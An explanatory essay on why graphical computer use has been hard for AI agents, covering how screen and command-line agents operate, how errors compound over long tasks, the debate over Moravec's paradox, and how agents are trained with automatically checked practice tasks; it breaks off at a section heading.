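# Graphical computer use as a bottleneck for AI agents

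## How an AI agent operates a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, such as filling in a web form, moving figures into a spreadsheet or changing a setting in a music program. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text, and usually images, to write replies to its input. The model cannot move a mouse by itself, so the software around it, called the harness, gives it a view of the computer, carries out the actions it writes and limits what it may do.

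People mostly operate computers through a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus on the screen. Language models became good at writing programs and solving mathematical problems well before they could reliably click through a menu, and researchers disagree about why this happened and how much it matters. Some attribute it to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as seeing and moving, are hard for machines. Others think developers had barely trained models in this skill and are now doing so. A third group thinks the screen hardly matters to an agent that can operate software by typed commands. Judging between these views requires knowing how an agent carries out a task.

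### One cycle on the screen

A screen-only agent sees screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard. At each step, it observes the screen, decides what to do and acts. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* describes this cycle in detail, and agents from other companies work in much the same way.

The harness captures the screen as an image and, if necessary, shrinks it to a size the model accepts. Models read images as tokens, the small units they also divide text into. Anthropic counts one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels takes 46 columns and 26 rows of patches, or 1,196 tokens, about as many as two pages of English. Other developers' models need a similar number. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives 1,229 tokens for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

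The model receives a screenshot, the task and a record of its earlier steps. It reasons in words and then writes an action in a fixed format. *CutVerse* (2026), a test of agents on media editing, used a typical prompt that asked the model for a short description of the screen, its reasoning, the name of an action and a pair of coordinates. A left click at (640, 60) lands 640 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 60 from the top. Turning an intention such as "press Save" into the right place on the screen is called grounding.

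The harness scales the coordinates back up to the real display, clicks there and takes a new screenshot, which starts the next step. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another action, or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds, which is 10 in Anthropic's sample code and 20 in a sample from OpenAI.

A model doesn't have to check the screen after every action. Claude can write a short batch of actions (click a field, type into it, take a screenshot), which the harness runs in order, stopping at the first one that fails. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write small programs, with loops and conditions, that move the mouse. Screenshots also accumulate in the model's memory, and a task of 318 steps with one screenshot each would produce about 380,000 image tokens. For many of its models, Anthropic suggests keeping only the last three screenshots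 and deleting older ones in batches. For its newest models, it advises condensing the history instead. With either method, an agent late in a long task relies partly on its own notes about what earlier screens showed.

### Renaming an audio track by screen and by command

Audacity is a free audio editor in which a new track bears the default name "Audio Track". Suppose the task is to rename the top track "Drums" and save the project. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, a comparison of screen and command agents, spell out the route through the screen:

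1. Click the small drop-down arrow next to the track's name. A menu opens.
2. Choose "Name...". A box for the new name opens.
3. Type "Drums".
4. Press Enter.
5. Press Ctrl+S to save.

An agent that checks the screen after every action needs six screenshots for this, or about 7,000 tokens of images. Each action also depends on the one before it. If the first click lands a few pixels off the arrow, no menu opens, and the next click hits whatever is where "Name..." should have been. Typed text goes to whichever control the last click activated, even if it was the wrong one.

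The other route uses a command line, a text window (also called a terminal) in which a person or program types instructions to the computer. A script started there can send Audacity commands through a "pipe", a channel between two running programs. Audacity's *Scripting reference* lists the commands, and four of them do the job:

```
SelectTracks: Track=0 TrackCount=1
SetTrackStatus: Name="Drums"
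Save:
GetInfo: Type=Tracks
```

Audacity numbers its tracks from 0, so the first line selects the top track. The selection has to come first because the renaming command takes no track number and applies to the current selection, as Audacity's *Extra Menu* page explains. The last line returns the list of tracks as text, so the agent can check the new name. The agent can run the whole sequence without knowing where anything is on the screen.

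Using commands also has drawbacks. According to Audacity's *Scripting* page, the pipe is off by default, so someone has to turn it on in the preferences and restart the program. It handles one project at a time, and a command that fails rarely returns a reason. An agent that typed `Track=1` by mistake would rename the second track, and without the final check it would have no sign of the error.

### Other channels

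Besides screenshots and typed commands, an agent can use the accessibility tree, a text list of the controls on the screen. Operating systems keep this list for screen readers, which read the display aloud to blind users. An entry can include a control's role (such as button or text field), name, state, position and supported actions. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) point out in *TACTILE* that a screenshot may show the word "Send" without revealing whether it belongs to a working button. The tree can show whether it does, and it often lets the agent trigger the button's "press" action without using screen coordinates.

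However, many programs fill in the tree badly or leave it out of date, and it may omit drawing canvases and media timelines. A single application can also list thousands of elements, most of them irrelevant. Liu and colleagues therefore built a tool that tries the tree first, then text recognised in the screenshot, then visual clicking, and checks the result after each action. Adding it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, raised the share of Mac desktop tasks completed within 100 steps from 41% to 50%. The share rose from 45% to 55% where the tree was useful, and from 28% to 33% where it was poor. Some of the gain probably came from the text recognition and the checking, since tasks with a poor tree improved too.

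*Computer Use Survey*, an overview on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes an intermediate method among others. The harness numbers the elements on the screen, or takes them from a web page's code, and the model writes "click element 7" instead of a position. The model doesn't have to work out coordinates, but it still has to pick the right element.

An application programming interface (API) is a set of requests that one program can use to operate another without a screen. Audacity's commands are effectively an API. Where a program has no API that suits agents, developers sometimes write a wrapper. *Audacity CLI*, on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, lets an agent add a track with `track add --name "Voice"` and read the result in a structured format. The package stores the project in its own file format and processes the audio itself, so it is closer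 to replacing part of Audacity than to controlling it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which software offers agents a catalogue of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. For example, *set_track_name*, a tool listed in the online directory Glama, renames a track in the music program Ableton Live. The agent supplies a track number and a name, without using the program's menus. An agent using MCP may still have to work through the graphical interface, though. The tool by Liu and colleagues is also an MCP catalogue, and its entries include clicking, scrolling and dragging.

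A catalogue of commands covers only the actions its developers included. *CUA-Universe* (2026), an environment for agents that use both the screen and commands, provides 16 commands for Audacity, including ones to import, select, fade, change the pitch of and export audio, but none is for renaming a track. To do that, an agent would have to use the general-purpose `run` command or the screen.

### Seeing, hitting, timing, and everything else

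The term "sensorimotor" skill, used in discussions of Moravec's paradox, comes from the study of bodies. A screen-only agent has no body, and most of its movements are specified by a pair of screen coordinates. For such an agent, the term refers to three abilities.

An agent can have trouble seeing what is on the screen. Shrinking a screenshot destroys detail. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840-by-2160 display, which becomes about 5 pixels wide at 1280 by 720. Claude can request a zoomed image of one region to recover the detail. Zooming doesn't help when the screenshot doesn't include the item at all, as with some drop-down menus, which the operating system draws outside the part of the browser that the screenshot captures.

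Another difficulty is clicking in the right place. A model can recognise a button and still give coordinates that miss it. Anthropic found that clicks on large and medium-sized controls were reliable at any sensible resolution, but clicks on checkboxes, tray icons and drop-down arrows, like the one in Audacity, were much less reliable. In the company's internal testing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus was the stronger reasoner, so a model that reasons better does not necessarily click more precisely.

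The remaining difficulty is acting in time. The program keeps running while the model works from a screenshot, so a dialog may have opened or a page finished loading before the click arrives. Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after each click to let the screen update, and the company recommends computer use for work where speed is not critical. *OpenComputer* (2026) timed agents on 343 desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 622 seconds per task using the screen and 141 using commands, while GPT-5.4 took 288 using the screen. Most office software doesn't change until somebody acts on it, so delays there make the work more expensive and keep the user waiting. In a live call or a fast game, a delay could make the agent fail the task.

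Knowing the software is a separate skill from seeing the screen and clicking accurately. An agent that does both perfectly might still not know that Audacity keeps a track's name behind an arrow. Planning is another separate skill, which includes choosing the order of actions, remembering which tracks already have their names, and noticing that the project still needs saving. When an agent fails to rename a track, any of these skills may be at fault, and the failures look alike from outside.

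Zhou and colleagues tried to separate failures caused by not knowing the steps from failures in carrying them out. They tested GPT-5.4 on 176 tasks through the graphical interface, with the original instructions and with versions that added the menu paths, the order of actions and the confirmations to expect. The added detail raised the completion rate from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task, and cut the average time from 397 seconds to 315. For this model, then, not knowing the steps mostly meant taking longer to find them. The remaining failures had other causes. The test doesn't show whether the model clicked in the wrong place or lost track during long sequences, but Zhou and colleagues suspect both.

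### How errors compound

Small error rates matter a great deal when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and nobody repairs failed steps, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 6 steps | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 21% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 94% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 73% |

OSWorld is a widely used test of short desktop jobs. The research group Epoch AI reports that the median task takes six actions by the shortest route, while about 12% of tasks need more than 20 and 5% need more than 50. If errors are independent and any one of them fails the task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete about 94% of six-step tasks but only about 4% of 318-step tasks.

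Real agents depart from the formula mainly because they can recover from mistakes. The new screenshot after each action shows whether, for example, a menu opened, and if it didn't, the agent can click again. If the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its failed steps, the effective success rate per step becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* at 99%, repairing nine in ten failures raises the effective rate to 99.9%, equivalent to making a tenth as many mistakes. The chance of finishing 318 steps then rises from 4% to 73%.

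An agent can also recover by switching from the graphical interface to the command line. In one run from *HybridCUA* (2026), an agent had to raise the maximum volume of the VLC media player from 125% to 200%. After six unsuccessful steps in the preferences windows, it found VLC's configuration file from the command line, changed the number and read the file back to check, finishing in nine steps. The formula would have counted this run as a failure because of those six steps.

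Steps are not independent either. If a harness shrinks its screenshots and does not scale the coordinates back up, every click lands off target in the same direction. If one computer in a hundred had this fault and every click on the others was accurate, the average success rate per click would still be 99%, but 99% of the 318-step tasks would succeed, because all the errors would fall on the same few tasks.

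Dependence between steps does harm when it makes errors harder to recover from. The ICLR survey describes agents that get stuck repeating the same failed action, so a second attempt is much less likely to succeed than a fresh one. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, which leaves any error uncorrected. Some steps, such as sending an email, also allow no second attempt. A low score on long tasks is therefore weak evidence about how well an agent clicks, unless we also know how often it catches its own mistakes.

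## The case that computer use repeats Moravec's paradox

The view that agents struggle with screens because of Moravec's paradox borrows an idea from robotics. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard, perhaps impossible, to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. In the essay *Computer Use* (2025), Yu Su, who studies AI agents at Ohio State University, gives two early examples of this pattern. Logic Theorist, a 1956 program, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. Ten years later, an MIT laboratory set students a summer project to write a program that would describe the objects in a picture. Programs did not do this well until the 2010s.

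Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. In the main passage, which Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Moravec credits the sensory and motor parts of the brain with a billion years of experience and puts the age of abstract thought at perhaps less than 100,000 years. Natural selection has had far longer to refine the older skills, so engineers have more to reproduce. People also use these skills mostly without awareness. Catching a ball feels simple because people don't know how they do it, and for the same reason nobody can write down the procedure for a machine.

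Moravec's paradox combines two claims. The first is that tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse. The second is that this happens because the skills people find easy evolved long ago and work unconsciously. Computer use could fit the pattern for a different reason, such as a lack of practice. If evolution is the cause, agents should improve at using screens about as slowly as robots improved at handling objects, but if agents mainly lack practice or information, they should improve once developers supply it.

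### Su's argument

In the summer of 2025, several laboratories' AI systems performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are written for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Computer-use agents at that time completed around 30–60% of the tasks on academic tests, and Su describes most of those tasks as far simpler than what real users would want done. Su says many unsupervised uses need a success rate of 95% or more.

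Davydova, Jeffries and colleagues (2025) called operating a graphical interface "a classic example of Moravec's paradox" in *OSUniverse*, a test of desktop tasks. They pointed to the OSWorld benchmark, where people had completed 72% of the tasks and the best agent 12% when the benchmark was released in 2024. In October 2025, Willison quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who included computer use among the things agents could not do.

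Su first claims that clicking and typing are only the surface of computer use, and that the screen is a "lossy rendering of a hidden program". An online shop's checkout page, for example, has underlying rules about what must happen before what, and about what each action changes. A screenshot shows a "Place order" button but not that the shop will refuse the order until the postcode passes a check. The agent has to work out such rules from what it sees, and its mistakes change things in the real world. Liu and colleagues note that a screenshot also usually doesn't make clear which control is selected or ready to receive typing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, describes a trade-off in which graphical control lets agents use old and proprietary software that nobody has written a connection for, but without the exact meaning that an API attaches to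 each operation.

Websites also differ in the words they use and the order of their steps. Roughly the same thing is an "issue" on GitHub, a "ticket" in Jira, a "card" in Trello and a "task" in Asana. Some shops require customers to log in before entering an address, while others create the account after payment. Mathematics and code follow formal rules, but developers design each website as they like and keep changing it. Su thinks it is implausible that one fixed model could cover all this variation, and expects reliable agents to combine a model with parts that adapt to each environment.

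The agent also lacks unwritten knowledge about its user. People ordering groceries know which brands they want and when the cheap version will do. Spelling this out in advance is tedious and often impossible, because people discover what they prefer only when they see the options. Offices have similar unwritten knowledge, such as the usual steps for claiming expenses or which purchases need whose approval. Su's extreme example is the control panel of Amazon's cloud business, where hundreds of services combine into thousands of workflows and professionals typically need months of training to earn a certificate. Su doubts that a general-purpose agent could acquire this kind of knowledge without learning on the job for a long time.

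### Patel's reasons for expecting slow progress

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, also expected slow progress, but for reasons related to training. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. Such an agent would do a person's taxes on request by searching email and shopping records, asking people for invoices and filing the form. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel predicted that these agents would take longer.

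Patel's first argument was about feedback. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. On a computer task, the agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and processing images and video takes extra computing power. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake would need about 24 attempts to finish a 318-step task once. At two hours each, those attempts would take two days of computer time, and a single pass or fail at the end of each doesn't identify which steps mattered.

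Patel also pointed to the lack of data. Language models learned to write from an enormous amount of freely available text, but there is no comparable collection of recordings of people using computers. Patel quoted the start-up Mechanize, which compared this to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. That would have been far too little, however much computing power the developers had. Su's related explanation for the shortage is that the internet mostly holds finished work, such as research papers, and little of the searching, drafting and correcting that produced it.

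Patel also argued from the pace of research that computer use would take longer than training models on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, because it involves a different kind of input and much less data. Training on such problems looks like a simple idea, yet nearly two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model to rely on it heavily.

Patel acknowledged that some of this might be wrong, since text might already teach a model a lot about how interfaces work, reinforcement learning might need little data, and models might write their own practice programs. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, matching what a competent manager could do in a week. Patel also compared computer use in 2025 to language models at the time of GPT-2, four years before GPT-4.

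These arguments depend on how models are trained, not on evolution, and developers can change how they train. In December 2025, Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress* described a supply chain of companies building practice environments for web browsing and Excel. Patel was still doubtful about the short term, reasoning that a system close to learning as people do would not need developers to train in such skills one by one.

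In November 2026, Patel shortened the general forecast for AI. Earlier that year Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel changed the forecast because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics, and because AI research seemed similarly easy to check. The new forecast was for AI as a whole, and is not evidence that Patel moved the 2028 date for taxes. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel remarked that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor". Patel still saw AI's abilities as uneven, and attributed this to models lacking people's ability to learn.

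### How easy computer use is for people

Computer use fits Moravec's pattern only if people find it easy, and surveys of adults only partly support this. In the first cycle of its Survey of Adult Skills, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested how well people solve practical problems with computers. Its *Adult problem solving skills* reports that 43% of adults scored at Level 1 or below. People at Level 1 could use email and a browser to solve a problem if it took little or no navigation. According to the World Economic Forum's *The four levels of computer skills* (2017), only 5% of adults reached the top level, while 4.7% failed a basic test that included using a mouse or scrolling through a web page.

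About a quarter of the adults received no level, and nearly six in ten of the rest were at Level 1 or below. Most people could use a mouse, but many could not get something done with unfamiliar software. Davydova and colleagues say that the average office worker could do every task in their test perfectly. That may be right, but office workers have had years of practice, so their performance doesn't show much about how naturally the skill comes to people.

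There is also some sign that people and agents find the same software hard to use. In a user study of *Morae*, an agent for blind and partially sighted people, one participant suggested that making an interface work with screen readers probably makes it easier for AI to navigate too. *Morae* (2025) adds that agents' difficulties often resemble the usability problems of human users. This evidence is weak because it rests on users' remarks and general observation, but Moravec's pattern would lead one to expect the opposite.

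Narayanan questions the pattern itself because nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, like football, or hard for people and easy for AI, like searching the web. They rarely discuss the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, or those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Someone who leaves out those last two groups will see a strong inverse relation between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI, whether or not one exists.

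This is a good objection to using the paradox as a law for predicting which abilities AI will gain next. It is weaker against Su's comparison, which is between two particular kinds of task. AI was winning at olympiad problems while failing at simple office tasks, and that needs an explanation even if the general pattern is an illusion. But the objection means Su's explanation needs support other than the paradox's reputation.

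### Knowledge, context and the screen

Su applies one part of Moravec's explanation, the role of unconscious skill, to computer use. In the essay, clicking and typing depend on several abilities that are often unconscious. Seeing the right thing on the screen is one, and the others include planning, memory, keeping track of a program's state and understanding social norms. The abstract of Su's 2025 workshop talk of the same title describes the missing ability as "everyday cognitive work". Su's definition of a computer-use agent includes programs that work through APIs and command lines as well as those that click.

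Su's reasons can therefore be sorted by whether they have much to do with perception and motor control, and by whether they would still apply to an agent that used commands.

| Su's reason | What the agent lacks | Seeing or pointing? | Would commands help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows little of the program | The program's rules and current state | Partly | Often, since many commands return the state as text |
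| Software differs between sites | Each site's names and order of steps | Slightly | Somewhat, but APIs differ too |
| Missing personal context | The user's habits and preferences | No | No |
| Tacit knowledge | Unwritten workplace practice | No | No |

These reasons also do not easily explain a gap between people and AI, because a person sees the same lossy picture as the agent and also meets new websites all the time. People cope because they have used a lot of software and can learn a new program by trying things. Users have an advantage over the agent in knowing their own grocery preferences, but a human assistant on the first day of the job would not know those preferences or who approves purchases. Tacit knowledge of this kind is unconscious because people picked it up through a few years of practice rather than through natural selection. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation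 that people know more than they can tell describes it better than Moravec's does.

Missing context also can't explain most of the low scores that Su starts from, because the tests give the agent a stated task with no personal history. Some instructions are vague, though. Davydova and colleagues complain that OSWorld's require a good deal of guesswork, and that an agent can't ask a question as a person would. Su's points about context and tacit knowledge are better reasons to expect agents to do worse in real offices than on tests.

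Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of interfaces more directly in *GUI Knowledge Bench*. They wrote 3,483 multiple-choice and yes/no questions about screenshots from 292 applications, and marked the relevant control with a box or dot so that the model didn't have to find it. Models mostly knew what individual controls were for, but were worse at recognising a program's state, predicting what an action would do, and judging whether a task was finished. Many also confused clicks with other kinds of action. Models therefore made errors even when they didn't have to point. But they still had to read the screenshots, and if a model misreads whether a switch is on or off, the mistake will look like a lack of knowledge.

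Zhou and colleagues found that written menu paths let GPT-5.4 complete only one more task out of 176. This is compatible with the result from Shi and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. An agent can use a list of steps to decide what to do next, but the list doesn't help much if the agent misjudges whether the last step worked. GPT-5.4 may also have known more about software than the models Shi and colleagues tested.

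Su also contrasts mathematics and code, which are structured, with websites, which are messy. This difference doesn't depend on the age of a skill. Narayanan doubts Moravec for a similar reason. Symbolic reasoning programs did well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, but failed in open ones, where they needed common sense. Narayanan also suggests that AI gets good at reasoning where it can check millions of attempts quickly, which is close to Patel's point about feedback. A mathematical proof is a closed task with a dependable check, while planning a trip across four websites is an open task without one. These differences explain the olympiad results and the poor office scores without any claim about the evolution of the brain.

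### Whether clicking is an old skill

People have used graphical interfaces for about half a century, far too short a time for natural selection to have shaped the skill. Taken literally, Moravec's explanation therefore implies that clicking, like mathematics, is a recent skill that should be easy for machines.

A defender can reply that clicking is new but draws on very old abilities. Moravec's essay *Ripples and Puddles*, published by Edge, describes older and newer layers of human ability. People invented clerical procedures within the last ten thousand years, as farming societies outgrew the social instincts of village life. Those instincts are millions of years old and rest on much older systems for perceiving and moving. Graphical interfaces seem to use this oldest layer deliberately, replacing typed commands with objects to recognise and point at. *LUMOS* (2026), a proposal for a machine-readable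 layer beneath the screen, notes that each such change in interfaces let a wider range of people use computers.

As it stands, this reply wrongly implies that mathematics should have been hard for AI, because mathematics also rests on old abilities. Mathematicians read with their eyes and write with their hands, and Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not exist as a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older ones.

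A mathematical problem usually reaches the model as typed text, whereas a screen-only agent receives a picture and has to recognise the letters, the buttons and their arrangement. The old abilities of seeing and moving matter only where the agent has to read the picture and place the pointer. An agent that receives an accessibility tree or types a command skips most of that work. Sight isn't essential to using a computer, since blind people do it with screen readers.

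Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a more careful version of the evolutionary explanation in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, which would take around 100 terabytes to describe, but the human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes. Evolution can therefore have shaped only the brain's structure, basic instincts and ways of learning, and each person has to learn the finished skills. Erdil expects the brain to be unusually good at learning skills that are both old and important for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. AI should catch up earliest on skills that lack this history and that it can learn from far more data than a person meets in a lifetime.

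By that reasoning, clicking through menus should be among the earlier skills for AI to master, provided the data exist. Patel complained in 2025 that they didn't. Erdil also offers a rough test. If average and excellent performers differ widely despite equal training, that suggests evolution has done little to optimise the skill. Adults' scores on the OECD's computer tasks vary widely, which would again suggest that problem solving with software is a recent skill, while the near-universal ability to use a mouse fits an old one. The survey can't settle the question, because participants had had very different amounts of practice.

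Erdil's expectations have changed quickly. In 2024 Erdil expected work that demands a lot of perception and movement to resist automation for longer than mathematics or programming. In November 2026, as Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil expected that during 2027 AI could beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Folding laundry is easier than plumbing, so this doesn't contradict the earlier forecast. But many video games demand the fast seeing and pointing that are hard for a screen-only agent, and if machines match an old skill within a few years, there is little reason to expect a long delay before they match newer skills related to it.

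Davydova and colleagues (May 2025) tested agents on computer tasks at several levels of difficulty. The second-easiest level had short tasks in which the agent mostly had to find and use a clearly defined button or text field. OpenAI's computer-use model passed 50 of the 58 tasks at that level, 11 of 32 at a level that involved several applications and remembering information between them, and 1 of 11 at the hardest level, which included drawing with the mouse and playing games in real time. The drop does not isolate a cause, since the harder levels require more motor skill as well as more planning. GPT-4o, a general model from the same company, passed only 4 of the 58 button-and-field tasks. The two models ran in different harnesses, which may account for some of the difference, but a gap that large between two models from one developer is hard to attribute to the evolutionary age of pointing.

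## The case that screen skills come with training

Training is a simpler explanation for the gap between OpenAI's two models on the button-and-field tasks. Steel.dev, which publishes benchmark scores, describes the first version of the computer-use model as GPT-4o's vision combined with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. If that is right, the two models processed images in much the same way, and most of the difference came from training and the harness.

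Some researchers think a lack of training explains agents' trouble with screens in general. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, suspect that models fail at complicated mouse actions largely because training data contains so few examples of them. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoftwareGym*, call the building of practice environments "a central bottleneck" for computer-use agents. If they are right, agents should already be good at screen actions with plenty of training data, and should improve quickly at the others once developers collect more.

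### Software as a training ground

Each robot that practises loading a dishwasher needs its own kitchen, and somebody has to unload the dishes after every attempt. Plates break, the arm can't safely move very fast, and checking whether a plate is properly in its slot takes a camera and some judgement.

An agent that practises on a spreadsheet needs only a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. Developers can run hundreds of copies at once, restore the starting state after each attempt, and check the result by reading the saved file. The spreadsheet program responds as fast as the processor allows, so most of the waiting is for the model. A 318-step task may need 24 two-hour attempts, which would take two days on one machine but two hours on 24 machines, at the same cost.

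Robotics researchers can simulate kitchens, but a simulator only approximates friction and soft materials, so a skill learned there may fail on real objects. An agent learning to use a computer can practise on the real program, such as the free office suite LibreOffice, running in a virtual machine.

This advantage is smaller for software that runs on somebody else's servers. OSWorld has 369 tasks, but researchers usually leave out 8 that depend on Google Drive, as Xie, Gao and colleagues did in *GUIDE* (2026). A developer can't copy and reset Google Drive like a file. Commercial programs also take work to install and control, and Jin and colleagues warn that agents trained repeatedly on the same few programs may learn those programs' quirks.

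Jin and colleagues therefore had AI models write the practice software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 designed and programmed each application, another model, Seed 2.1 Pro, tested it with mouse and keyboard, and GPT-5.5 then repaired whatever had failed. The average share of tests passed rose from 54.9% for the first version to 91.5% for the third. In a separate comparison that started from 50.4%, repairs guided by screen tests raised the share to 83.1%, while repairs made only by reading the code lowered it to 48.8%.

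The result was 182 desktop applications, including mail programs, photo editors and spreadsheets. In a sample of 20, each took about four hours and $71 to make. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about $13,000.

Some researchers hope that skill learned on software will also carry over to physical tasks. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) describes an agent that entered four computer-vision competitions by operating purpose-built programs with a mouse and keyboard. But the programs export a prediction or a planned path, so the competitions test spatial judgement but not the ability to grip and move real objects.

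### From labelled screenshots to whole tasks

Laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish little about how they train their models, but researchers who release open models have described the main stages.

The first stage teaches grounding. A training example consists of a screenshot, an instruction such as "click Save", and the rectangle that the Save button occupies. The model predicts a position, and training adjusts it towards positions inside the rectangle. Nobody has to draw the rectangles by hand, because the program that displays the button already has its position. Zhang and colleagues collected web pages, opened them in an automated browser and ran a script that recorded the position of every button.

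The positions of spreadsheet cells are harder to get. For *DragOn*, Bout, Langevin and Riochet (2026) filled each cell with its own colour, took a screenshot, located the colours, and then restored the original formatting for the final picture. They report that one earlier collection, OS-ATLAS, covers more than 13 million screen elements, and that another, UGround, covers 10 million.

Early agents mostly picked from controls that the harness had numbered. This limited them to what the harness had found, which usually left out targets such as a gap between two letters or a point on a drawing. Researchers have since moved to models that write coordinates directly. Bout and colleagues cite UGround as evidence that an agent working from the screenshot alone can match or beat agents that also read the accessibility tree.

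A grounding model still needs instructions on what to click, which can come from a general model that plans. Agent S2, released in March 2025, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to plan and a version of UI-TARS, a model trained on screens, to find the targets. The planner's instructions are in words, and some information gets lost. If the instruction is to click "the arrow next to the track name" and the screen has four tracks, the grounding model may be unable to identify the right one.

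An end-to-end model handles the screen, the reasoning and the choice of position itself, so nothing is lost between two models, but it needs far more training data. UI-TARS, from January 2025, was an early example. In one exercise shown in *UI-TARS* (2025), the model received two consecutive screenshots and had to describe what had changed and what the user had probably done in between. This teaches the effects of actions, an area where Shi and colleagues found many models weak. According to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), UI-TARS combined a large collection of screen data with explicit reasoning and repeated rounds of learning from its own use of computers.

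Later models had more practice, from more automated sources. OpenCUA (2025) gave researchers an open foundation for building computer-use agents. EvoCUA (2026) automatically generated tasks, each with a way to check the result, and collected large numbers of attempts. Jin and colleagues tested models from all three families under the same conditions on 244 OSWorld tasks, normally counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

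| Model | Solved |
|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 33.2% |
| OpenCUA, 7 billion | 35.3% |
| EvoCUA, 8 billion | 56.6% |
| OpenCUA, 32 billion | 48.8% |
| EvoCUA, 32 billion | 67.6% |

EvoCUA scored about 20 points higher than OpenCUA with a similar number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. This fits the view that screen skills come with training, but it does not isolate the effect of practice, because the general models the developers started from had improved too.

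### Rewarding the right final state

An agent can practise without a person watching only if a program can check whether the agent succeeded. The program inspects the state of the computer after the agent stops. Jin and colleagues' tasks each have a hidden specification of the starting state and the expected final state. The agent sees only an ordinary request, with no hints about menus or how the checker works.

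In an invented example, a practice spreadsheet contains three invoices, and the request is "Mark Acme's overdue invoice as paid and save the file."

| Row | Customer | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Acme | 3 March | Overdue |
| 3 | Acme | 9 April | Open |
| 4 | Birch | 3 March | Overdue |

The checker opens the saved file and runs three tests:

1. The status in row 2 is "Paid".
2. Every other cell matches the starting copy.
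3. The file still has its original name and format.

The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that changes row 2 and saves gets 1. If it forgets to save, it gets 0, even though the screen shows the right answer, because the file on disk still contains "Overdue". An agent that marks both overdue invoices as paid also gets 0. Without the second test it would get 1, and training would encourage carelessness. Jin and colleagues put similar traps into their test tasks, including objects that the agent has to leave alone.

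In one common form of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward from its own. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these scores. A failed attempt may contain five good actions and one bad one, and all six become slightly less likely. Over many attempts this mostly evens out, because the good actions also appear in successful attempts.

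If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing. This is why task length matters. If an agent gets 95% of steps right and never recovers from a mistake, about 91% of groups of eight attempts at a six-step task contain both successes and failures. On a 318-step task, even with 99% of steps right, about 72% of groups contain no success.

Patel's worry about slow feedback therefore applies mainly to long tasks, and developers can begin with short ones. Jin and colleagues grade their practice tasks as easy, normal or hard, and in the hard ones each stage depends on the one before. They scored and filtered the resulting attempts, then trained a model to imitate the ones they kept. ComputerRL, which *Beyond Task Completion* describes, instead applies reinforcement learning directly. It runs many desktops in parallel, checks the results automatically,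 and updates the model without making the desktops wait for one another.

### How well models find things on the screen

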